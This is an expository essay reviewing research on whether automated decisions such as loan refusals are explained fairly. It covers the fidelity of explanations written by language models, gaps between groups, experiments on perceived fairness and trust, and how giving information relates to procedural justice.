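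Software can catch this kind of error. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one program extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the letter and compares them with the original table. Another turns any mismatches into instructions for a rewrite. This check can't test claims the language model adds that have no counterpart in the table, such as a reason why long loans are risky.

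A letter can also pass such a check and still leave the person stuck, as the explanation to the public housing family did. To see how common this is, Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations of refusals from 20 language models. The cases were invented and fell under seven sets of rules, including those for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. In 37% of the explanations that correctly gave one complete reason, no change to the facts mentioned would have reversed the refusal.

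When cases had more than one reason for refusal, explanations from leading commercial models passed 92–99% of the time, compared with 23–70% for the smallest models. But the commercial models averaged only 84% when there were four or more separate reasons.

An auditor who checks only whether the reasons are true may miss this failure. Arunkumar had three language models rate explanations. When the models rated whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84–89% of explanations at least 4 out of 5, and their ratings barely separated the explanations that passed from those that failed. When they rated whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model scored a passing explanation above a failing one about 97% of the time.

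Telling the models to name every rule behind a refusal helped all the weaker ones. It also lengthened the small models' explanations from an average of 3.3 facts to 4.6, and most of them included more facts irrelevant to the refusal. Supplying a complete list of reasons from the decision software worked best, with a 95% pass rate for the three models Arunkumar tried. This supports having ordinary software work out the reasons and using the language model only to put them into words.

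An explanation can mention the right facts and still give bad advice. Arunkumar also had 13 models address their explanations to the person refused, then made exactly the changes each explanation proposed and reran the cases. The advice worked in only 8–56% of explanations, depending on the model. A lender could run the same check on every letter before sending it.

### Whether some groups get worse explanations

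Average fidelity can be high even when the explanations for a minority are poor. Suppose 900 of the lender's 1,000 past applicants belong to one group and 100 to another. If the explanation agrees with the model for 97% of the larger group and 77% of the smaller one, overall fidelity is still 95%.

Balagopalan and colleagues found similar gaps in real data on income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it fell as much as 21% below the average. Rebalancing the data used to build the explanations, or giving more weight to groups with poor results, often narrowed the gaps but didn't close them.

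Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose a general definition of equal treatment in explanations:

P(explanation | relevant facts, group A) = P(explanation | relevant facts, group B)

In other words, if a man and a woman have the same income, debts and credit record, each should be as likely as the other to receive any given explanation. From this and earlier research they draw five requirements:

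- The lender applies the same criteria to similar people.
- The explanation stays the same if only the person's group changes.
- The overall pattern of explanations is the same across groups.
- Acting on an explanation costs one group no more than another.
- Every group is equally able to understand, contest and act on its explanations.

According to Popoola and Sheppard, no existing metric captures comprehensibility. Their six-step audit therefore ends with a study of whether people from the affected groups can identify the main reason for a decision and know how to contest it. They also warn that auditors who see only a model's outputs can't certify that its explanations are fair, because a company could show them a better-behaved model than the one it uses.

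The requirement about overall patterns is hard to accept as it stands. If women in some region earn less and so have higher debt ratios, accurate notices to women will mention debt more often. A lender could even out the pattern only by changing its model or misreporting its reasons. The equation also doesn't measure how good the explanations are, so a lender that sent everyone the same bare refusal would satisfy it. Comparing groups is therefore useful only alongside the other measures.

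Van den Bulck and colleagues compared letters written by language models. They took 400 people for whom a prediction model had produced a bad result, such as a refused loan or a denied promotion, and had five language models explain each result. Some versions of the prompt included facts such as the person's sex, age or race, some left them out, and others replaced them with different values.

The explanations differed between groups for two separate reasons. First, the language models made plausible but false statements about certain values in people's non-sensitive data, and those values were more common in some groups than in others. Second, when the prompt included sensitive facts, the models gave less explanation to groups that have historically faced discrimination or that stereotypes link to worse results, or described them more negatively.

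Using a more accurate language model removed the differences in accuracy, and leaving out the sensitive facts removed most of the other differences. Neither step was enough alone, so a lender should take both. The lender loses very little by leaving out the sensitive facts, since a language model can explain an applicant's debt ratio without information about the applicant's sex.

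## Whether people who feel well informed have been well informed

Most experiments on automated decisions ask people whether they feel well informed but do not test what they learned, which is much harder. On the first view, people's answers nearly settle whether an explanation is fair. Supporters of the other views can rely on those answers only if better explanations get better ratings. Research on managers suggests that explanations usually make people feel more fairly treated, but people may expect different things from a lender's software than from a manager.

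### Fuller explanations get higher ratings

Schoeffer and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They asked 397 people about refused loans, dividing them at random into four groups. The first group read only that a finance company had refused someone a loan and had promptly notified the applicant. The second also saw the eleven factors that the company's model used, with the applicant's own details. The third saw all this and a ranking of the factors by importance, and the fourth saw all this and three counterfactual explanations. For example, one applicant earned $3,069 a month and wanted to borrow $71,000 over 40 years. He would have got the loan with a term of 34 years or less, a co-applicant earning at least $800 a month, or a property in a rural area.

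Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with five statements based on the researchers' standard for adequate information. The researchers also asked how trustworthy the system seemed and what information was missing.

| What participants saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| The factors as well | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
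| The ranking as well | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| The counterfactuals as well | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

The full set of explanations raised the average rating for informational fairness by almost one point, from slight disagreement to moderate agreement. The list of factors contributed little, and the difference between 2.71 and 2.93 could easily be due to chance. People who saw the list often asked why the company used those factors and not others, or which ones had counted against the applicant. The ranking and the counterfactuals each clearly raised the rating. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) describes a pilot with 58 people in which the average rose similarly, from 2.79 with the factors alone to 3.92 with all the explanations.

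Unlike the first group, the other three also learned that software had made the decision, which may have hidden some of the benefit of the list. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) mentions an experiment by Rader and colleagues in which people rated a system as less fair merely because they learned it used AI.

The last column of the table probably understates how many people wanted to know more, because the researchers assumed that anyone who left the question blank was satisfied. Nobody who saw the counterfactuals asked why the company had refused the loan, although people in every other group did. Some still wanted to know the acceptance thresholds, which the invented lender could supply by giving its pass mark.

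People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly also rated the information more highly. This link was about two-thirds as strong as the effect of the amount of information. These people may have understood more of what they read, or confident people may simply give higher ratings, even when they have learned no more than others. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they tested neither people's knowledge of AI nor their understanding of the explanations.

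Trust rose less than informational fairness did, and no single addition raised trust by a statistically significant amount. Once the researchers controlled for how well informed people felt, extra information had a small negative effect on trust. One likely reason is that the list showed people that the company considered gender, which many thought wrong even if they were glad to know it.

### Experiments that found less

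Other researchers have seen much smaller effects. Binns and colleagues showed 325 people twelve invented cases each, such as refused loans and expensive car insurance. Each person saw either no explanations or one style throughout: weighted factors, counterfactuals, similar past customers or group statistics. The style generally made little difference to people's ratings.

In a second experiment, 65 people read about customers whom four companies had turned down, each using a different style of explanation. This time the ratings clearly differed, and explanations that cited a similar past customer tended to be rated lowest. The researchers suggest that people who keep seeing one style stop noticing it and react to the case instead. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested versions of the same four styles on predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend.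 Explanations based on similar cases again seemed slightly less fair than some of the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *What to expect from opening up ‘black boxes’?*, asked 209 healthcare workers to imagine that a person or an automated system had refused their request for time off. Some got no reason, and others got one based on either equal treatment or what each colleague had earned. Participants who got no reason rated a human decision-maker lower on informational fairness than those who got one did, but they did not rate an automated system lower.

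People may rate an explanation from software as highly as one from a person. *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations in Human vs. Automated* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) reports an experiment in which 196 people read the same full explanation of a refused loan. Half believed that it came from a company representative and half that it came from a system. The system scored 3.68 for informational fairness and the human 3.47. Since everyone got an explanation, the experiment can't show how much the explanation helped. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes another study, in which explanations narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions.

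Differences between the experiments could explain much of the disagreement. Schoeffer and colleagues kept adding information, while Binns and colleagues replaced one kind with another. People are more likely to notice when they get more information than when they get a different kind, unless they can compare the two kinds.

Expectations probably matter too. Someone whose manager refuses a request without a reason may feel insulted, but many people are used to computers that give no reasons. One of the loan participants who had received no explanation remarked that this "seems to be standard practice". If people expect no explanation from software, not getting one won't lower their ratings much.

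The content of the explanations may account for the rest. The healthcare workers already thought an automated system would be more consistent than a person, so a reason based on equal treatment may have only repeated what they assumed. The loan participants learned things they could not have guessed, such as what income would have been enough. This suggests that an explanation of an automated decision raises ratings when it contains something new, but researchers would have to vary expectations and content in the same experiment to confirm it.

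### Imagined refusals and real ones

Participants in the loan experiments judged a stranger's refusal, and the healthcare workers only imagined their own, so nobody in either group lost anything. Almost half of the 397 loan participants were students, and their average age was under 26, so many may never have applied for a mortgage.

Real applicants could respond more or less strongly. Someone who needs the money has a reason to read the letter carefully, and the combined studies of job applicants found larger effects in real hiring than in laboratories. But someone who has just lost a house may be too upset to rate the lender's explanation favorably.

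Bapna, Benson and Funk (2021), in *Rejection Communication and Women’s Job-Search Persistence*, ran an experiment on people whom a staffing company had rejected. They randomly assigned the reason each candidate received, then looked at who applied for future jobs. Women were less likely than men to apply again, but this gap almost disappeared when candidates heard that they had lacked "fit" rather than "quality". Because the reasons were random, the candidates were reacting to the wording rather than to the company's judgement of them personally. The study shows that a single word in a rejection can change what people do next, although it is about recruitment in general rather than automated decisions.

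### When a rating ought to rise

Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, object to the common assumption that an explanation has succeeded if people think better of the system. If the system is unfair, they argue, a good explanation should reveal the unfairness and make people think worse of the system. Explanations should therefore raise perceived fairness if and only if the system is fair.

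The criterion needs adjusting for informational fairness. Suppose the lender deducted 60 points from every woman's score and told the applicant so. She should rate the procedure low but the information high, because the lender disclosed the deduction. Schoeffer and colleagues recognise this in their later paper, where they would ideally expect fuller explanations of an untrustworthy system to raise perceived informational fairness and reduce trust. Conversely, an empty or false explanation deserves a low rating for information even if the procedure is fair.

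People can give such ratings only if they can tell what kind of explanation they have. The applicant can see whether a letter mentions her own debt ratio, and she has some idea of whether she can follow it, so her rating may be a reasonable guide to specificity and a rougher one to comprehensibility. But she can't tell whether the letter is accurate or complete, which is why the false letter about five years of credit history could satisfy her.

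A loan applicant may spot a mistake about herself, such as a false missed payment, but most people know little about how lenders assess them. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) describes how people fill such gaps with rules of thumb and with their own picture of how a system works, which is often incomplete or wrong. A system can therefore seem unfair even though it passes formal tests of fairness, or seem fair even though it fails them.

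### Whether people notice an unfair model

The experiment by Dodge and colleagues is somewhat encouraging. They used records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, to build two versions of a model that predicted who would reoffend. In the first, being African American raised a defendant's predicted risk. For the second, they adjusted the data so that race had almost no effect.

They then asked 160 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, how fairly the software had made each of six predictions. Each participant saw predictions from only one version, with one style of explanation. In some cases the defendant's race was decisive, meaning that the model would have made the opposite prediction about someone of another race with the same record.

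People rated the more biased first version as less fair than the second, and gave especially low ratings where race decided the prediction. Explanations of the individual case exposed this problem better than general accounts of the model did. A counterfactual explanation worked best, unsurprisingly, since participants read directly that a white defendant with the same record would have got a different prediction.

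But a third of the participants thought that using race to predict crime was fair, or were neutral about it. They rated the two versions about equally and gave higher ratings overall. They had seen the same facts in the explanation but did not consider them a problem. Ratings can therefore reveal unfairness only when the raters share the standard that the system violates. Schoeffer and Kuehl plan for this by asking participants whether this kind of unfairness would trouble them.

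Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the results can't show that explanations made people better judges. Race was also easy to spot because it was named among the factors, and companies that discriminate rarely make it that obvious.

### Bias through a proxy

A model can disadvantage women without using gender if it uses a proxy, which is something that tends to go with gender. Goyal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice this. They took real loan records from the American lending website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender and university. One kind of model used the applicant's gender, while the other used the university instead and penalised people who had attended women's colleges. Each participant saw a set of applicants in which the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time.

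The researchers showed 350 people ten applicants each, with the model's predictions, and asked them to judge who would repay on time. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each factor had counted for or against the applicant. Afterwards, all of them learned that the model favoured men, and some of those in the university groups learned which colleges were mostly attended by women. They then judged ten more applicants.

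| Comparison | Model that used gender | Model that used university |
|---|---|---|
| Chart against no chart | People noticed the unfairness more, but judged fewer women likely to repay | People noticed it no more, and judged fewer women likely to repay |
| Chart with full disclosure against chart alone | No clear change in how unfair the model seemed, but people judged more women likely to repay | People noticed the unfairness more, and judged more women likely to repay |

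The results in the first row weaken the hope that explanations will expose discrimination. Although the charts were accurate, people who saw them followed the biased models more closely than people who had no explanation. When the model used the university, the people who saw the charts followed it without noticing anything wrong.

Their written comments suggest why. Without the chart, people relied on their own opinion of a college, but with it, some took the model's penalty as evidence about the college itself and wrote that a graduate of a women's college had not gone to a good one. Others gave the model the benefit of the doubt even after learning that it was biased, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

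People who had the chart and a disclosure of the bias recognised unfairness more often than those who had neither, but their own decisions were no fairer. In all groups, people still treated women better than the model did.

These participants played the part of the lender. A woman whom the model had penalised for her college would have more reason to be suspicious, and she would know that it was a women's college. But she would see only her own result, while the participants could compare ten applicants.

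The invented scorecard might also contain a proxy. Goyal and colleagues mention that the length of a person's credit history can stand in for age. The lender gives five points for each year of credit history, so someone who first borrowed at 18 can have at most 25 points at 23, but 150 at 48. The 125-point difference is more than twice the amount by which the applicant failed. It may be justified, because a long record gives a lender more evidence. But an applicant who reads "length of credit history" in a notice may never think about age, and so never ask for the justification.

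People may punish a company for being open. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which explanations that highlighted protected characteristics, such as gender, made a system seem less fair. Participants then overruled its predictions more often, including when this made the results less fair. In the loan experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, some people assumed that a company that listed gender as a factor must be discriminating against women, although gender was the least important factor in the model. A lender that honestly lists such a factor could get worse ratings than one that discriminates through a proxy.

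A more direct approach is to give people information about the bias itself. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with the help of AI recommendations, some of which came with explanations based on formal definitions of fairness. These explanations made the decisions fairer, but the researchers generated them with random numbers instead of measuring a real model. The experiment shows that people can use such information, but it doesn't show that a company would supply it accurately. The participants were also making the decisions themselves, whereas an applicant who learns that a model is biased can't correct the result herself.

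### Explanations without content

People sometimes respond to the form of an explanation even when it has no content. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, describes an experiment in which a person asked others at a photocopier to let them go first. The person gave no reason, a real one (being in a rush), or an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

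| Size of the favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but it did not help when the favour was larger, presumably because people were more attentive.

Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice with a real explanation, an explanation that carried no information, or no explanation. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The experiment was very small, involved a minor decision, and measured trust rather than informational fairness.

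A lender might give an empty reason for refusing a loan, such as "We refused your application because our system found that you did not qualify." The photocopier results suggest that this would not satisfy someone who badly wants a loan. So does the research on managers, in which polite messages without real reasons did more harm than silence. But a longer and more technical letter could be just as empty, and the applicant would be much less likely to notice.

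In the experiment on refused loans, every group that got more information also got a longer text, so some of the rise in ratings might be a response to length. The ranking put credit history first for every applicant, but the man who wanted to borrow $71,000 already had a good credit history. Participants who read his case learned something true about the model but very little about why it had turned him down. Across the experiment, adding the ranking nevertheless raised the average rating from 2.93 to 3.30. Giving another group a quarter of a page of irrelevant facts about the company would have shown how much of that gain came from the content.

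### Choosing the account that people like best

A company can usually explain one decision in several true ways, because it can choose the comparison group, the method of calculating each factor's importance, the counterfactual, and how much to leave out. If it tests several versions on volunteers and sends applicants the one with the highest ratings, applicants may be more pleased with the explanation but learn less about the decision.

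The invented lender could write, "We never consider sex, race or religion, and we score everyone with the same formula." This is true and might reassure the applicant, but she would not learn from it that the lender had counted a missed payment against her.

Northeastern University describes an experiment by Yakov Bart and other researchers in which people thought a hiring algorithm was fairer when they learned that it was "blind" to characteristics such as gender, race or age. The models that penalised women's colleges were also blind to gender in this sense, and their owner could truthfully have advertised them that way.

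Applicants don't always accept reassurance, though. Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler surveyed nearly 250 people about hiring decisions. According to the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, they concluded that employers should not try to persuade applicants that AI is unbiased, because applicants won't believe it and may resent the attempt. The two findings may be compatible, because "We do not use your gender" is a specific claim about a model's inputs, whereas people would rather decide for themselves whether an AI is unbiased. If so, companies will do better with narrow claims that are accurate but incomplete, which are also harder for a regulator to object to.

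A ranking can reassure people in the same way. Many of the loan participants who disliked seeing gender on the list felt better once they saw it ranked last. But the ranking was an average over all applicants, so gender could still have been decisive for a few of them. A company that knew how people react could look for a ranking method that puts the most embarrassing factor last.

Decision-makers can also be tempted to blame the software. In the second part of the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants acted as decision-makers and could delegate the decision to an automated system. Those who handed over an unpleasant decision often treated the system as responsible for it afterwards. A company that tells its customers the software was responsible has not told them the reason for the decision.

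None of this requires an outright lie, so a check for false statements would not catch it. As with measures of fidelity, regulators could require companies to commit to a method of explanation before seeing any ratings.

### A study that could settle the question

Schoeffer and Kuehl have outlined much of the experiment that researchers need. They would build a fair lending model and an unfair one that decides mainly by gender, and assign participants to one of them at random. Participants would see one of four styles of explanation, or none. A style that works should make the fair model seem fairer, and the unfair one less fair, than they would seem with no explanation.

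This would show whether people can recognise an unfair procedure from an honest explanation. To find out whether they can recognise a bad explanation, researchers would also have to vary the quality of the explanations. For each model, one group could get an accurate account, another an empty account of the same length, and a third a plausible account of rules the model does not use. Some of the unfair models should use a proxy for gender, because using gender openly makes the test too easy.

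Ratings alone would still not be enough, so participants should also have to use the explanation, for example to find a mistake in their record. They would take this more seriously if they had something at stake. Researchers could offer payments instead of loans, as in the Kenyan experiment. People could apply for a well-paid online task, and researchers would use a scorecard to choose among them. Rejected applicants would receive an explanation, rate it, and get a second chance.

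The important comparison is between people's ratings of their explanations and their results on the second attempt. If people given accurate explanations rate them highest and also do best, regulators could use satisfaction surveys as a cheap check on lenders. If people are just as pleased with empty and false explanations but then fail, the surveys would be worthless for that purpose.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Individual ratings in the loan study typically differed from the average by about 1.1 points. If an explanation changed ratings by 0.3 points more for a fair model than for an unfair one, researchers would need roughly 420 people in each of four groups, or about 1,700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That would test only one style of explanation. Dodge and colleagues had 20 people for each combination of model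 and style, although each person judged several cases.

Lenders could run part of the study on real applicants. They could not send false explanations, which would be unethical and, in the United States, illegal. But a lender could write several accurate notices, assign them at random to the people it refuses, and ask recipients to rate them. It could then count how many recipients correct a mistake in their file and how many apply again and succeed. If the highest-rated notice leads to the fewest corrections, the lender should send a different one.

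## Whether good information makes a procedure fair

Suppose the lender now sends the applicant a letter with the true reasons, the whole formula and an address for reporting mistakes. She knows far more than before, but the letter doesn't change how the lender scored her. Some people would say that the letter makes the procedure fairer, because giving reasons is part of treating someone fairly. Others would value it only because it helps her find and correct unfairness. Still others would say that the letter describes the procedure without making it any better or worse.

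Psychologists haven't settled this either. Bobocel and Zdaniuk note that some class explanations under interactional justice, some under procedural justice and some under informational justice. Researchers who study algorithms disagree too. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* puts a transparent process under procedural justice but adequate explanations under interactional justice, while Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues treat transparency as one part of procedural justice.

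### Reasons as part of a fair procedure

Bobocel and Gosse (2015), in *Procedural Justice*, write that early researchers assumed people want fair procedures because these lead to better outcomes. In 1988 Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that this couldn't explain all the evidence. People also take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in a group, so a fair procedure can matter to them for its own sake. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, cite research in which people thought an outcome fairer if they could express their opinion, even if only after the decision was final.

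Reasons may matter in the same way. If the applicant is about to emigrate, will never deal with the lender again, and has no mistakes in her file, the reasons are of no practical use to her. Yet if the lender asked about her income and debts, judged her on them, and told her nothing, she could reasonably feel that it had treated her as someone who didn't deserve an answer.

Bies and Moag were more cautious. They distinguished a procedure's formal structure from the way people carry it out, but accepted that both might belong to a broader idea of procedure, since people often know a procedure only from how someone carries it out. They also thought poor treatment would count against the procedure only if people blamed the organisation rather than an individual. An automated refusal involves no loan officer to blame, so applicants would probably blame the lender for a bare email.

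American constitutional law offers some support. Governments may not take away a person's liberty or property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that officials must tell welfare recipients why they plan to stop their payments, and must hear them before doing so. In 2017 a federal court let Houston teachers take their school district to trial because they had no way to check the software-generated scores that could get them fired. But the judges in both cases were largely worried about mistakes, so the rulings also support the idea that information is a means to something else, here accurate decisions. Due process also doesn't bind private lenders.

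A lender can fake respect, which weakens the argument from respect. The false letter about five years of credit history would make the applicant feel that the lender took her seriously. Respecting her therefore has to mean giving her the real reasons, however she feels about them. Even then, respect is only one part of a fair procedure, because a lender can be honest about a formula that discriminates.

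### Information as a means of checking

Thibaut and Walker found that people wanted to present evidence even when a judge fully controlled the verdict. The researchers thought this was because presenting evidence gave people some indirect influence over the result. Information can be valuable for the same reason, since an applicant can't dispute a record she doesn't know about. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that explanations should cover the whole life of a system as well as its final output, to support such challenges.

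Even an excellent letter explaining a decision achieves nothing if nobody at the lender reads complaints. How useful information is depends on what the recipient can do with it.

If information is only a means, as this argument implies, the lender could stop providing it wherever something else works better. Audits, for example, may be better at detecting discrimination. The applicant who is about to emigrate would have no claim to reasons at all, which seems wrong to anyone who thinks the lender owes her an answer.

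### Leventhal's six rules

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules people might use to judge a procedure. They were mostly speculation at the time, but later research has supported them. The next table applies them to the lender's full letter.

| Rule | What the letter helps her check | What the letter can't secure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the same criteria apply to everyone and over time | Whether the formula gives her 420, and gives a friend the score the friend received | That the lender uses it for people she doesn't know |
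| Bias suppression: self-interest and prejudice play no part | Whether the formula includes her sex or religion | That no other factor acts as a proxy for them |
| Accuracy: the decision rests on good information | Whether her income, debts and payments are right | That the weights predict who will repay |
| Correctability: there is a way to change wrong decisions | Where to send an objection | That someone will consider it properly |
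| Representativeness: the procedure reflects the concerns of everyone affected | Whether the formula ignores something important to her, such as her rent record | That people like her had any say in its design |
| Ethicality: the procedure fits accepted moral standards | Whether she objects to any of the factors | That the lender will drop a factor she objects to |

The letter helps her check part of what each rule requires, but the lender has to do the rest. Under the consistency rule, there may still be a lot she can't check. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, distinguishes this rule from the demand that similar people get similar outcomes. A lender could refuse a man and a woman with identical records but use a different formula for each. Their outcomes would match, and neither could detect the inconsistency from a refusal that gave no reasons.

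People may also ignore what they can't see when they judge whether a procedure is fair. Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, interviewed 652 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police or courts. Seven things independently affected how fair they thought the authorities had been, including honesty, lack of bias and the chance to correct errors. Consistency was not among the seven, although earlier studies had found it the most important of Leventhal's rules. This may be because a person stopped by the police rarely knows how the police treat anyone else.

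The rules can also conflict. In Tyler's example, judges can fit a sentence to each offender only if they can give different sentences for the same crime. The lender faces a similar choice over whether to make an exception for an applicant with six years of rent payments. A clear letter would show her which choice the lender had made, but not whether it was right.

### Information as a separate matter

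The best argument for separating informational fairness from procedural fairness is that a lender can achieve one without the other. A lender that tells applicants it deducts points from every woman's score has explained its procedure clearly, but the procedure is biased. Another lender might use sound weights and correct data and handle appeals carefully, but reject applicants without giving reasons. Judging the two separately prevents a lender from using a good explanation to excuse a biased procedure.

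Researchers can also assess a procedure without considering what anyone said about it. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed people online about which facts an algorithm could fairly use, and built measures of procedural fairness from their answers. On two real datasets, they found that making a procedure fairer in this sense reduced accuracy somewhat but did not necessarily make outcomes much less fair. Colquitt's factor analysis also supports treating procedural and informational fairness as separate, since people rated them differently.

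But correctability can depend on information. The second lender's appeals office is of little use if applicants never learn what to appeal against. A procedure that relies on applicants to report errors can't be sound without explanation, even if its formula is sound. Information is therefore necessary to a fair procedure under some of Leventhal's rules and separate from it under others.

### Transparency and explanations people can use

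According to Lee and colleagues, transparency can promote procedural fairness but doesn't guarantee it, because people who learn a standard may think it unfair. They also distinguish between explaining an algorithm's general rules and explaining a particular result. The lender explains its rules if it publishes its formula on a website, and it explains a result if it shows the applicant how her own figures add up to 420.

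A person may benefit from information that doesn't explain the decision made about them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information that they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Its example is how uncertain a model is about a case, which can help someone argue for overturning a refusal.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 58 people to compare five explanations of a refused home loan. The explanation that combined counterfactuals with the effect of each factor got the most votes for being easy to understand, suggesting what to do and helping someone contest the decision. Counterfactuals alone got the fewest votes for being easy to understand. Asked what they would want to contest, 28 people mentioned the factors or their weights,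 which a single counterfactual mostly leaves out, and ten objected to the use of AI.

### An experiment on explanations and appeals

Yurrita and colleagues used these answers to design a larger experiment, and registered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The 267 people in the final sample read about a bank that had refused a loan to someone called Kim. Everyone saw the list of facts the bank had asked Kim for, such as income and credit score. The researchers varied four other things, which made 24 versions of the story.

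| What varied | Versions | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | None, or the weight of each factor with counterfactuals | The explanation raised informational fairness |
| Human oversight | None, or an employee who checks cases where the system is unsure | No effect found on procedural fairness |
| Appeal | None, an objection with new information, or a fresh review by another person | Both kinds of appeal raised procedural fairness |
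| Purpose of the loan | A holiday or a house | No effect found on either kind of fairness |

The explanation accounted for about 22% of the variation in informational ratings that the other factors didn't explain. Appeals accounted for about 14% of the corresponding variation in procedural ratings. The researchers had expected explanations to change how much an appeal mattered, for example by giving people reasons to question the procedure, but found no evidence of this. One possible reason is that they had left gender out of the bank's factors, whereas people in the loan study by Schoeffer and colleagues saw gender listed and objected.

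Ratings of procedural and informational fairness both helped predict how fair people thought the process was overall, and together they accounted for 46% of the variation. Each extra point for procedural fairness went with an overall rating 0.87 points higher, compared with 0.27 points for informational fairness. The researchers found no clear sign that good information strengthened or weakened the link between the procedural rating and the overall one. People gave all these ratings in one sitting, so the figures can't show that one judgement caused another. But they suggest that a good letter would do little to make up for a procedure that people think is unfair.

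The separate effects are less striking than they look because they partly reflect what the questions asked. One of the seven questions about procedural fairness asks whether there is a way to correct the decision, so telling people about an appeal was almost certain to raise the score. Appeals had by far their largest effect on that question. Likewise, the questions about information ask whether the bank explained itself thoroughly. The effects were also not fully separate. Further analysis suggested that explanations made the process seem more consistent, probably because people could see that the bank used the same criteria for everyone.

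Other answers show that an appeal may do little by itself. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated Kim's chance to have a say negatively in all three cases: −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an objection and −0.65 with a fresh review. Human oversight slightly lowered ratings for consistency and lack of bias, and *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* concludes that merely having a human present may not make a process seem fairer. Yet 75 participants asked for more human involvement. Many wanted Kim to be able to discuss the decision with someone, which neither form of appeal offered.

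The written comments also show a conflict between giving more information and keeping the explanation easy to understand. Of the 133 people who saw no explanation, 115 said the bank should give a detailed one. Of the 134 who did see one, 70 praised its detail and 51 wanted to know more about the process or the system. But 23 warned that more information could make the explanation harder to understand, or accessible only to people who know about AI.

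These ratings show how fair people thought it was for the bank to refuse a stranger, and most of them thought the factors the bank used were reasonable. They never found out whether the appeal worked, so a bank could get the same ratings for an appeals office that rejects every case.

### When understanding lowers the rating

The experiment by Lee and colleagues involved real but small decisions about how 71 people, in 23 groups, would share snacks and drinks that they could keep. Each person gave points to the items they wanted, and an algorithm on the website Spliddit divided the items. People rated the result, then rated it again after seeing how the algorithm worked and a table of everyone's points and items. Finally, they could change the division, first individually and then together, before a last rating. The next table shows how fair they thought their own share was, from 1 to 7.

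| Participants | Result only | After the explanation | After a chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought their share fair at first | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Had doubts at first | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |

Some of this movement may be a statistical effect. If researchers group people by an unusually high or low first rating, the next rating tends to be closer to the average even if nothing has changed. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what the explanation did.

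Some people who got their first choice assumed that everyone else had too, and they lowered their ratings when the table showed that others had received much less of what they wanted. Others disagreed with the algorithm's definition of fairness, which was to maximize the product of everyone's points. Suppose three people could get items worth 50 points each, or items worth 90, 60 and 40. The products are 125,000 and 216,000, so the algorithm would choose the unequal division. One participant would have preferred to narrow the gap.

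For these people, the lower rating is a success because it is based on facts, while their first rating was based on a wrong guess about the others or the algorithm. The loan applicant might likewise think less of the lender once she learns that its formula ignores the age and size of a missed payment.

The explanation also led twelve people to blame a disappointing result on the participants, who had assigned the points, and not on the algorithm. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". A borrower who is refused a loan could make the same mistake. Once she knows that her debt ratio counted against her, she may blame herself for the debts and never ask whether three points for each percent is reasonable.

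Ratings recovered once people could change the division, although only 22% of the groups did so. Some tried other divisions and found none they thought better, while others valued hearing why people wanted particular items. The chance to make changes always came last and included a group discussion, so the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the order and the discussion. The experiment also let people change the outcome themselves, which no lender will let refused applicants do. A borrower's nearest equivalent is to try different figures in the formula and put new evidence to someone who can overturn the refusal.

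Lee and colleagues point out that designers who learn that openness lowers fairness ratings among people who do badly can either treat those people better or tell them less. If regulators judge lenders only by applicants' fairness ratings, lenders will often find it cheaper to tell applicants less.
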